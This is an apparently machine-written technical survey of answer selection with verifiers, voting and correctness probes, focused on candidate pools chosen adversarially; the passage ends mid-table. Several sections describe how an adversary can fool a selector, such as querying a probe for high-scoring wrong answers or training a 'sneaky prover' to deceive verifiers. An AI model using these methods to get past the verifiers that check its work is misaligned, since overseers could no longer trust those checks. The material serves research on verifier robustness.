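# Selecting Among Candidate Answers with Learned Error Detectors When the Candidates Are Adversarially Chosen

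## How answer selection works and what an adversary can change

Answer selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A system collects several candidate answers to one question, scores each one, and returns one of them. The idea is older than today's language models. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of ways to use more computation on an answer, traces it to parsing and speech recognition, where programs produced a list of guesses and then reordered it with a second scoring step.

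A generator, usually a language model, produces answers, and the answers to one question make up the candidate pool. A selector scores the pool and returns one answer from it. The selector is meant to improve on the preferred answer, which is the answer the model gives without a selector. Usually the generator fills the pool by itself, so the pool contains an answer that fools the selector only by chance. An adversary who can choose some of the candidates can search for such answers.

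### Producing and scoring candidates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and researchers usually treat its output as the model's preferred answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so repeated runs can give different answers.

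The temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero.

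Best-of-n samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The score can come from a verifier, which is a model trained or prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. It can also come from a correctness probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts correctness from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a question and an answer. Probes can pick better answers than greedy decoding gives, which explains much of the interest in them.

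Two other scores need no extra training. One is the likelihood P(a|q), the probability the model assigns to answer a given question q. It is the product of the answer's token probabilities, so length alone lowers the score. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025), a study of what models encode but fail to express, therefore also uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

The other is P(True), from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability the model gave to the option labelled "True". In a variant, they first showed the model several of its own samples as brainstormed ideas. P(a|q) measures how likely the model is to write an answer and P(True) how likely it is to label that answer true, and the two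 can differ.

Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, ignores scores and returns the most common final answer among the samples. A weighted vote combines voting with scores. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) sums a verifier's estimated probabilities of correctness over all samples that reach the same final answer, then returns the answer with the largest total. Both kinds of vote need a program that can tell whether two answers match, which is easier for integers than for essays.

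### Five answers to one question

Take the question "Who wrote *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*?" The right answer is Mary Wollstonecraft. Suppose each word is one token, and the model puts 0.55 on "Mary" as the first word and 0.30 on "Thomas". After "Mary" it puts 0.50 on "Shelley" (Wollstonecraft's daughter, who wrote *Frankenstein*), 0.30 on "Wollstonecraft" and 0.10 on "Astell", an earlier English writer on women's education. After "Thomas" it puts 0.98 on "Paine", who wrote *Rights of Man*. Greedy decoding goes to "Mary" and then to "Shelley", and gets the question wrong. Five samples at temperature 1 might look like this, with all scores invented:

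| Sample | Answer | Likelihood | P(True) | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary Shelley | 0.275 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Thomas Paine | 0.294 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Mary Wollstonecraft (correct) | 0.165 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Mary Shelley | 0.275 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Mary Astell | 0.055 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Majority vote returns Mary Shelley, with two votes of five. Ranking by likelihood returns Thomas Paine, the most probable complete answer. Greedy decoding missed it because the most probable first word led to several surnames that split the probability. P(True) returns Mary Astell, by a margin of 0.03. Best-of-five with the probe returns Mary Wollstonecraft. A vote weighted by the same probe scores returns Mary Shelley, whose two samples total 0.80, against 0.71 for Mary Wollstonecraft.

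AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, so only the order of the scores matters, and chance is 0.5. In the table, the correct answer can be paired with each of four wrong ones. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all four pairs, for an AUC of 1; P(True) does so in three, for 0.75; and likelihood does so in one, for 0.25. P(True) therefore ranks answers clearly better than chance but still selects a wrong one, because a single wrong answer scoring above the correct one is enough to cause an error.

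*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that going from one sample to two helps exactly when the AUC on the question exceeds one half. Write p for the chance that a single sample is correct and A for the AUC. Two samples are both correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case the selector picks the correct one with probability A. The gain over a single sample is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1). With more samples, the result depends increasingly on the highest-scoring wrong answer, and errors start to appear among the high scores.

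An AUC pooled over many questions can overstate how well a score selects among answers to the same question, because it also rises when the score separates easy questions from hard ones. A score that assigned the same number to every answer to a question could have a respectable pooled AUC and still be useless for selection. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by counting correctly ranked pairs within each question.

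### Coverage failures and selection failures

Coverage is the share of questions whose pool contains at least one correct answer. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, a pool of n samples contains a correct answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) starts from this formula. The model above gives Mary Wollstonecraft a probability of 0.165, so five samples include that answer about 59% of the time, and it takes 17 samples to pass 95%.

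The formula holds for one question at a time. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that applying it to a benchmark's average p overstates coverage whenever questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model never gets one question right and gets another right 40% of the time. The average is 20%, for which the formula gives 67% coverage from five samples. The true coverage is 46%, because more sampling doesn't help with the first question.

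In practice, researchers estimate coverage from samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) draw a large batch, count the correct samples, and calculate how often a random subset of a given size would contain at least one. In the table, four of the ten possible pairs of samples include Mary Wollstonecraft, so the estimated coverage for a pool of two is 0.4.

A selector's accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of questions whose candidate pool contains a right answer, because a selector can only return an answer from the pool. A repair step may write a new answer, so *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) separates repair from selection. A coverage failure occurs when the pool contains no right answer, so a better selector would not have helped. A selection failure occurs when the selector passes over a right answer in the pool. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification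 Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures selection failure as coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers.

The selection advantage is the accuracy of the selected answers minus the accuracy of the preferred answers on the same questions. Suppose greedy decoding supplies the preferred answers and gets 60 of 100 questions right, and 80 pools contain a correct answer, including the pools for all of those 60. The selector corrects 12 of the greedy errors and spoils 5 answers that greedy decoding had right, so it gets 67 right. Its advantage is 7 points, out of a possible 20. Of its 33 errors, 20 are coverage failures and 13 are selection failures. Hu also counts fixes and harms, but uses the first sample as the baseline. Separate counts are useful because a selector that fixes 12 answers and harms 5 is riskier to deploy than one that fixes 7 and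 harms none, even though both have the same advantage.

Selectors can be compared only on pools that contain both correct and incorrect candidates, because all selectors score the same when every candidate is right or every one is wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) therefore compares selectors only on mixed pools. An ordinary selector also cannot signal a coverage failure, where no candidate is correct, because it always picks the candidate with the highest score. Choosing the best of several options is easier than judging whether any of them is correct, a distinction that Kadavath and colleagues tested by replacing one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above".

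### Natural, hard and adversarial pools

A natural pool consists of candidates sampled independently from the model, without regard to the selector. Yano and colleagues assume such a pool, with candidates drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Natural pools can still be hard to judge, so candidates from outside the model are not automatically more dangerous. Gekhman and colleagues sampled their wrong answers from the model because names picked at random would mostly be too obviously wrong to make a useful test. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model's own samples may be harder for it to judge than options from a third party, since the samples may lie close to the model's boundary between valid and invalid answers.

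A hard pool contains wrong answers that someone designed to resemble right ones without using the selector. For the Wollstonecraft question, a well-read examiner would replace Thomas Paine with Catharine Macaulay, Mary Hays, and Olympe de Gouges, who published a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791.

An adversarial pool contains candidates chosen to make this particular selector return a wrong answer. Suppose the examiner runs a few dozen names through the probe, finds that Mary Hays scores 0.83, and adds that name to the five samples in the table. The probe now returns Mary Hays. The same name could have turned up in a hard pool, but this pool is adversarial because the examiner used the probe's scores to choose it. An adversarial candidate can look absurd to a person, as long as the probe selects it.

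Real set-ups can fall in between. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one model defends a wrong answer to a science question before a second model, the verifier. In one condition, the defending model picks a plausible wrong answer and argues for it, which is close to a hard pool. In another, it is also told that the verifier is a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. This gives it some knowledge of the selector, but much less than it would get from seeing the selector's scores.

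### What the adversary can do

Security researchers describe an attacker by goals, capabilities and knowledge, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this division for attacks on image classifiers. In answer selection, the attacker may want the system to choose any wrong answer or a specific one, which is harder to achieve. Four powers cover the capabilities and knowledge that matter for answer selection.

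- The adversary may supply one candidate or all of them. Against best-of-n a single high-scoring wrong answer is enough. Against majority vote the number of copies counts: to make Mary Hays win outright in the table, the adversary would need to add three. The number of candidates it can try in private matters as well. If a correct answer outscores 99% of the wrong answers the adversary can draw, a hundred independent draws still turn up a wrong one that beats it about 63% of the time.
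- It may or may not have access to the selector. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lays out the usual scale, from white-box (full knowledge of the system and its defences) through grey-box and black-box to no-box (no knowledge and no direct access). Somebody who can submit answers and read back scores can keep whatever scores highest. Somebody with no information about the selector can only build hard pools and hope.
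- It may be able to remove correct answers. This turns every question into a coverage failure and defeats all selectors equally, so a test that allows it reveals nothing about the selector. A fair test keeps at least one correct answer in each pool.
- It may be able to retrain the generator. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) includes a "sneaky prover", a model that learns to write wrong solutions that a verifier scores highly. Its samples are independent draws from one model, exactly as in a natural pool, and nothing in the sampling procedure gives the attack away. Malice is optional here, since any developer who trains a generator to raise a selector's score may produce something similar by accident.

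A test also has to specify whether candidates must be sensible answers of the right type, because a score that ranks names well may be unpredictable on a string of punctuation. It must specify what the adversary cannot change as well. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, covers attacks at every stage of a system's life, and a presentation of it by Vassilev lists control of the training set among an attacker's capabilities. An adversary who could corrupt the selector's training data would have little need for clever candidates, but the adversary considered here faces a selector that has already been trained.

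### Does a natural advantage predict an adversarial one?

Suppose we measure a selector's selection advantage on natural pools, then measure it again on adversarial pools that each still contain a correct answer, keeping the selector, the questions and their preferred answers the same. We can then ask whether the first measurement predicts the second. It might predict the sign, so that a selector that helps on natural pools at least does no harm on adversarial ones. It might predict the size. Or, given several selectors, it might predict only which one has the largest advantage on adversarial pools.

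A learned selector whose score depended only on correctness would be unaffected by who supplied the candidates, just as a proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones whoever submits them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats this robustness as a separate requirement for a good verifier. The verifier should be sound, meaning that its acceptances track the truth, and should take little compute to run. It should also be robust under optimisation, so that a generator trained against it cannot systematically earn reward for false claims. The paper argues that only formally grounded domains, such as proof checking, program execution and games, have verifiers that meet all three requirements.

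An advantage on natural pools may not carry over to adversarial ones, because it is an average over the wrong answers the generator happens to produce, and an adversary can choose different ones. In the hundred-question example, the natural advantage was 7 points. If every pool contains a correct answer, the adversarial advantage is only guaranteed to lie between −60 and +40 points.

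## Selecting answers with trained verifiers

Most trained verifiers follow a recipe from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper also introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. GSM8K no longer challenges the best language models, but researchers still test selectors on it, usually with small generators, because a program can check every final answer.

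### Building a verifier

The recipe has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on worked solutions, so that it writes full solutions ending in a final answer. This model is the generator.
2. Sample many solutions to each training problem (Cobbe and colleagues drew 100). Label a solution correct if its final answer matches the known one, and incorrect otherwise.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
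4. For a new problem, run best-of-n with the verifier's scores.

The labels take little work to produce because nobody has to read the solutions. Some of them are misleading, since a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. The verifier also learns only from the mistakes its own generator makes, which some researchers try to fix by adding deliberately deceptive solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues stopped training the generator after two passes through the training problems. With more passes, its greedy answers kept improving, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 100 samples fell because the samples varied less in approach. This also left a verifier less to choose from.

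According to *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), a prevalent design for the verifier is a language model that outputs one number r between 0 and 1 for each solution. Training minimises −log r on correct solutions and −log(1 − r) on incorrect ones. An incorrect solution adds 0.69 to the loss if it scores 0.5 and 4.6 if it scores 0.99, so training penalises confident mistakes most. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead and found that the choice made almost no difference.

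In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that predicted correctness after every token learned more slowly than one that judged only the finished solution, but it ended up more accurate. They suspected that predicting after every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning, whereas a single prediction at the end lets it memorise right answers.

### Gains up to 400 samples, then a fall

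A 6-billion-parameter generator, with a verifier of the same size choosing among 100 samples per problem, slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once by greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was roughly equal to that from a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised answers before it learned anything general about correct reasoning.

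They also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately, and a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They inferred that the verifier may often use fairly coarse heuristics to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones, without checking them thoroughly. If so, its accuracy depends on where the solutions come from, because a heuristic that catches one generator's usual mistakes may miss those from another source.

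Accuracy with the smaller model rose as the pool grew to about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that a larger search brings a growing risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These solutions came from ordinary sampling, not from an adversary. The verifier selects the solution it scores highest, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scores above all the correct ones.

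Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer worked better than taking only the top-ranked one. Three to five voters worked best with 100 samples, and about 30 with 3,200 samples. With voting, a single wrong solution with an unusually high score loses to a right answer that several good solutions share. Later selection rules penalise rare answers for a similar reason.

### Outcome verifiers, process verifiers and weighted votes

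An outcome verifier is trained on final answers, while a process verifier judges the steps. Uesato and colleagues built both and had each make a prediction after every step of a solution. The outcome verifier was trained to predict whether the finished solution reached the right answer, and the process verifier whether all the steps so far were correct. If a solution has an error in step two and another in step four that happens to cancel it, the outcome label is "correct" throughout, while the process label becomes "incorrect" at step two and stays that way.

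Process labels require human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, giving 9,856 labelled steps. On GSM8K, with 96 samples per problem from a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, majority vote got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, the outcome verifier 14.8% and the process verifier 14.1%. The human labels therefore improved final-answer accuracy very little. One possible reason is that the outcome verifier had largely learned to judge steps too. Its predictions agreed more closely with the process labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it may be specific to the dataset.

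Both verifiers worked through a weighted vote. If v(yᵢ) is the verifier's score for sample yᵢ, each final answer f receives the total

W(f) = Σ v(yᵢ), summed over all samples yᵢ whose final answer is f.

The selector then returns the highest-scoring solution that reaches the winning answer. With the fine-tuned model, the weighted vote lowered the error by about one percentage point compared with returning the top-scoring solution overall.

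A simple case shows why summing helps. Suppose the verifier scores each sample 1 or 0 and errs independently with probability ε. A right answer with a copies then gets an average total of (1 − ε)a, and a wrong answer with b copies gets εb. The right answer has the higher average total when a/b exceeds ε/(1 − ε). With 10% errors, it can win against almost nine times as many copies of a wrong answer. With 50% errors, the rule reduces to a plain majority vote. This benefit depends on the errors being independent. A real verifier that misjudges one solution will probably misjudge others like it, and summing then counts the same mistake repeatedly.

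### Verifiers that reason before they judge

An ordinary verifier outputs only a numerical score for a solution. Zhang and colleagues instead trained generative verifiers, which answer in words. In the simplest version, the prompt ends with a question about whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". This resembles P(True), except that the model is trained for the task. This version did about as well as an ordinary verifier or slightly better.

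Gains were larger when the verifier wrote out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. Because a single check can be wrong, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks per solution and averaged the probability of "Yes" across them. To produce training examples, they had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write checks with access to a correct reference solution, and kept the checks whose verdict matched the label. Filtering by verdict alone would have been weak, because a guess matches the label half the time.

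In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. A sampled solution priced the whole bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. An ordinary verifier scored the wrong solution 0.999, and the reasoning verifier scored it 0.0015.

Selecting answers with a 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved by Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%. Reasoning verifiers trained only on grade-school problems also raised accuracy on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. This checking takes a lot of computation. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues report that lightweight verifiers that generate no text, combined with majority voting, can match or beat generative verifiers when both use the same amount of computation.

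### What a verifier's mistakes cost

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how much selection loses when the verifier errs at a known rate. Hou drew 32 samples for each of 512 GSM8K questions from OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. A program that compares answers with the reference served as a perfect verifier. Hou then flipped its verdicts at random with a fixed probability, or replaced it with a check of the answer's format. The last column gives the share of the gap between taking one sample and selecting with the perfect verifier that each selector closes.

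| Selector | Accuracy | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 0.209 | 0% |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 44% |
| Perfect verifier | 0.772 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 0.211 | 0% |
| Format check only | 0.213 | 1% |

A verifier that is right 90% of the time has an AUC of 0.9 here, if ties count as half, but it still loses 43% of the possible gain. Most of the loss comes from pools with few right answers. If two of the 32 answers are right, a verifier with 10% flips accepts 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones on average, and a random pick among the accepted answers is right only about 42% of the time. If 20 were right, it would accept about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and almost any pick would be right.

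At 30% flips, the verifier falls 17 points behind majority vote, which needs no verifier. The format check is useless because about 94% of the model's answers had the required format, so it accepted nearly all of them.

The baseline in the table is a single sample at temperature 1, which makes every selector look better than it should. Greedy decoding with the same model scored 0.423 on a different set of GSM8K questions. If that figure carries over, the 10%-flip verifier beats greedy decoding by about 11 points and majority vote beats it by about 3, while the 30%-flip verifier scores about 14 points below it.

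The same 10% of flips did no measurable harm when Hou used the verdicts as a reward for training the generator. Training averages over many samples, while selection depends on the single top-ranked answer. Hou's flips were also random, whereas a trained verifier's mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of wrong answer. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless we know how often those answers appear in the pool.

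### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

Majority vote usually fails when the generator's most frequent answer is wrong, so a verifier can help most on those questions. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* tests an inverse model as a verifier on such questions. The inverse model receives the question and the answer and predicts the reasoning, whereas a language model normally writes its reasoning before its answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model assigns to the candidate's reasoning, given the candidate's own answer. Training on correct solutions alone worked badly because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. The training objective therefore adds a penalty unless reasoning that led to right answers outscores reasoning that led to wrong ones by a set margin.

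The generator was a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and each mixed pool held 32 samples. The test used GSM8K and Countdown, a task in which the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

| Pools | Countdown: inverse model | Countdown: majority vote | GSM8K: inverse model | GSM8K: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.969 | 0.753 | 0.765 | 0.754 |
| Right answers in the minority | 0.929 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.193 |
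| Right answers in the majority | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.927 | 0.997 |

The inverse model and the vote nearly tie on GSM8K because two large effects nearly cancel. Across the 472 GSM8K pools, the inverse model gets about 27 more right than the vote where right answers are in the minority, and about 23 fewer where they are in the majority. In the minority pools, it doubles the vote's accuracy but still picks a wrong answer more than 60% of the time.

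Countdown is an easier test for the inverse model because its answer is a whole expression, which reveals much of the solution and gives the model more to compare the reasoning with. Surface features also help. Returning the sample with the shortest reasoning scored 0.869, well above the vote, because failed attempts on Countdown tend to be long. The inverse model beat a length rule by 6 to 13 points at every sampling budget, so length doesn't explain all of its success, but an adversary could easily make length misleading by writing short wrong solutions.

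### Proofs and long tasks

Correct answers that differ from each other split the vote, a problem that *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) identifies in causal reasoning. One of the paper's selectors is a softer kind of vote, which returns the candidate set that overlaps most, on average, with the other candidates. Voting on proofs is harder still, since two correct proofs may share hardly a sentence.

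Labelling by final answer also fails for proofs, because an invalid argument can end in a true conclusion. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected five judgments of each proof from three language models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from each batch and discarded batches where the models' labels were unreliable, which left about 20,900 labelled examples. The verifier writes an analysis and a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the verdict matches the label. A guess matches the label half the time, so training could also reinforce incoherent analyses that reached the right verdict by chance. Yang and colleagues added a second model to withhold the reward from such analyses.

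Their largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on a human-labelled test, compared with 72.5% for its base model. They tested selection on a small set of 18 competition problems, each with 48 human-labelled candidate proofs, and calculated how often the top-scoring proof in a random subset of k was correct. The 8-billion-parameter verifier selected better proofs than its base model and was competitive with commercial models.

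The same verifier's errors on single proofs are more worrying. Averaged over the error types that Yang and colleagues distinguish, it recognised only about 57% of the wrong proofs and accepted the rest. Its overall accuracy was 76.8% on the original test but 58.2% on a version in the style of a maths forum, and an adversary can freely choose a proof's style.

A strong general model can also serve as a verifier without being trained as one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare pairs of attempts at long computer tasks, rating each attempt on a 20-level scale. Their score is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a rating of 5 and 0.4 to a rating of 4, an ordinary judge's score is 5, while the averaged score is 4.6. The finer score separates attempts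 that would otherwise tie. On one pair of attempts, a judge with a five-level scale preferred the right one in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88, so breaking ties by a coin toss would make it right about 56 times. The averaged score with 20 levels was right 77 times and wrong 23.

They repeated the ratings, split them into three criteria and ran a tournament among the candidates. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and 83.1% of attempts succeeded. Selection raised the success rate to 86.5%, with coverage at 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are repairs to real software, the pool held one attempt from each of three models. Selection raised the average success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, with coverage at 84.4%. The best of the three models has a benchmark score of 76.8%, so selection gained 1.4 points over always using that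 model. In both tests, selection achieved well under half of the possible gain.

### When a verifier beats majority vote

A verifier tends to be more accurate than voting when the generator's most common answer is often wrong and the verifier is reliable on that type of problem. It tends to be less accurate when voting accuracy is already close to coverage, or when the problems fall outside the verifier's training domain.

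Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared a plain vote with a weighted vote on five benchmarks, using a maths model of 1.5 billion parameters and a process verifier of 7 billion. The verifier's score for a solution is the product of its step scores, so ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60. A single sample averaged 47.9%, while with 25 samples the plain vote averaged 56.2% and the weighted vote 59.4%. The exception was Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, where the plain vote scored higher with five samples (54.6% to 51.4%) and the two were level with 25.

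The comparison changes when the verifier's computation is included. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that a weighted vote over five samples takes slightly more computation than a plain vote over 25, because the verifier is much larger than the generator. With these sample sizes, the plain vote does better on average, by 56.2% to 54.5%. The weighted vote keeps a clear lead only on MATH, the benchmark closest to the verifier's training data.

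A process verifier can also guide the generator while it writes. Beam search proposes several next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the best scores, and extends those. The selector's own scores then shape the pool, so it is no longer natural. Beam search guided by the product of step scores did well on MATH but averaged 46.0% over the five benchmarks, worse than taking a single sample. Steps that only restate the problem are correct and can score highly without advancing the solution. On two benchmarks outside the verifier's training domain, a wider search lowered accuracy further.

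A verifier can also beat the vote because it would have answered the question better than the generator did, which has little to do with selection. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separated the two effects on questions about videos by giving five verifiers the same fixed pool of candidates. The weakest verifier gained most from seeing the candidates. Whether a verifier beat the vote depended first on how far the vote was below its ceiling, and only then on the verifier's strength. Weak verifiers also tended to choose by a candidate's position in the list instead of by the video. On one benchmark where the vote left room for improvement, a verifier built on a different model from the generator beat the vote by 7.94 points.

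## Selecting answers with probes of the model's internal states

A trained verifier has to process every candidate from scratch, often with a model as large as the generator. A correctness probe needs far less compute because its score is a single weighted sum of activations that the generator already computed while writing the answer. However, researchers usually evaluate probes by pooled AUC, which can overstate how useful they are for selecting answers.

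### Training a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers, each list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe takes one list, h, and computes

score = σ(w · h + b).

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. A typical procedure has five steps.

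1. Ask the model many questions with known answers and record what it writes.
2. Label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known one.
3. Pick a layer and a token, and save the activations there for every answer.
4. Fit w and b by logistic regression, so that right answers score close to 1 and wrong ones close to 0.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens, and keep the combination that works best on questions held back from training.

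Best-of-n selection then uses the probe's scores. The probe can also score an answer the model did not write, once the model has processed the question and that answer together.

The choice of layer matters moderately, but less than the choice of token. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, got their best results from the middle to later layers. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and found a broad plateau in probe performance about 60% to 65% of the way through the layers.

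### Reading the answer's own tokens

Earlier probes usually took their activations from the end of the question or the end of the reply. Orgad and colleagues took them from the exact answer tokens, which they define as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, whatever the model writes afterwards. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". To find them, a program searches the reply for the known answer, and if it isn't there, a language model extracts the short answer.

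Orgad and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, using greedy answers. They also used three of the datasets in their selection experiments. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions, and Math contains arithmetic word problems. Winobias contains sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the model must identify which person the pronoun refers to.

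The table gives the AUC of each score for two of the models. The logit score is the lowest raw token score within the exact answer. This was the best logit-based method in the main comparison.

| Score | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
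| P(True) on exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

*Mistral is Mistral-7b-instruct and Llama is Llama-3-8b-instruct.*

Moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the exact answer raises the AUC in every column, by as much as 0.18. The probe's advantage over token probabilities is less consistent. With the base version of Mistral-7b (before instruction training), the lowest token probability in the exact answer reached an AUC of 0.85 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

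The probe at the end of the question would be useless for selection, despite its AUC of 0.72 to 0.82. It uses activations from before the model has written anything, so it gives every answer to a question the same score. Its AUC therefore reflects only differences between questions, which may also inflate the AUC of a probe on the answer tokens.

### Choosing from 30 samples

To test selection, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and returned the one that the exact-answer probe scored highest. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with a random pick from the 30 samples as an extra baseline.

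| Model | Task | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct | TriviaQA | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Winobias | 77 | 77 | 77 | 79 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | Math | 55 | 52 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | TriviaQA | 69 | 67 | 71 | 73 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Winobias | 75 | 74 | 76 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8b-instruct | Math | 89 | 87 | 91 | 91 |
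| Mistral-7b | TriviaQA | 63 | 54 | 65 | 62 |
| Mistral-7b | Winobias | 69 | 58 | 62 | 83 |
| Mistral-7b | Math | 25 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8b | TriviaQA | 66 | 58 | 68 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8b | Winobias | 73 | 61 | 66 | 84 |
| Llama-3-8b | Math | 30 | 47 | 62 | 70 |

The probe beats greedy decoding in 11 of the 12 rows. Its largest advantages, 35 and 40 points, come from the base models on Math, where greedy decoding is a weak baseline that does worse than a random sample. Majority vote alone gains 24 of those 35 points and 32 of the 40.

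The probe beats majority vote in nine of twelve comparisons, ties in two and loses in one. The loss is on TriviaQA with the base Mistral model, where token probabilities also matched the probe's AUC. The probe's gain over the vote is at most four points on TriviaQA but up to 21 on Winobias. Winobias has only two plausible answers per sentence, so a probe trained on its labels may partly learn to solve the task itself. The large gains there therefore don't necessarily show that the model's internal states already contained the answer.

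### Gains where the most common answer is wrong

Orgad and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions by the pattern of the 30 samples to see where the gains came from. The table gives each selection rule's accuracy with Mistral-7b-instruct, in percent.

| Pattern of the 30 samples | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in at least half | 6 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| All right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
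| Mostly right | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right answer never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right answer at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
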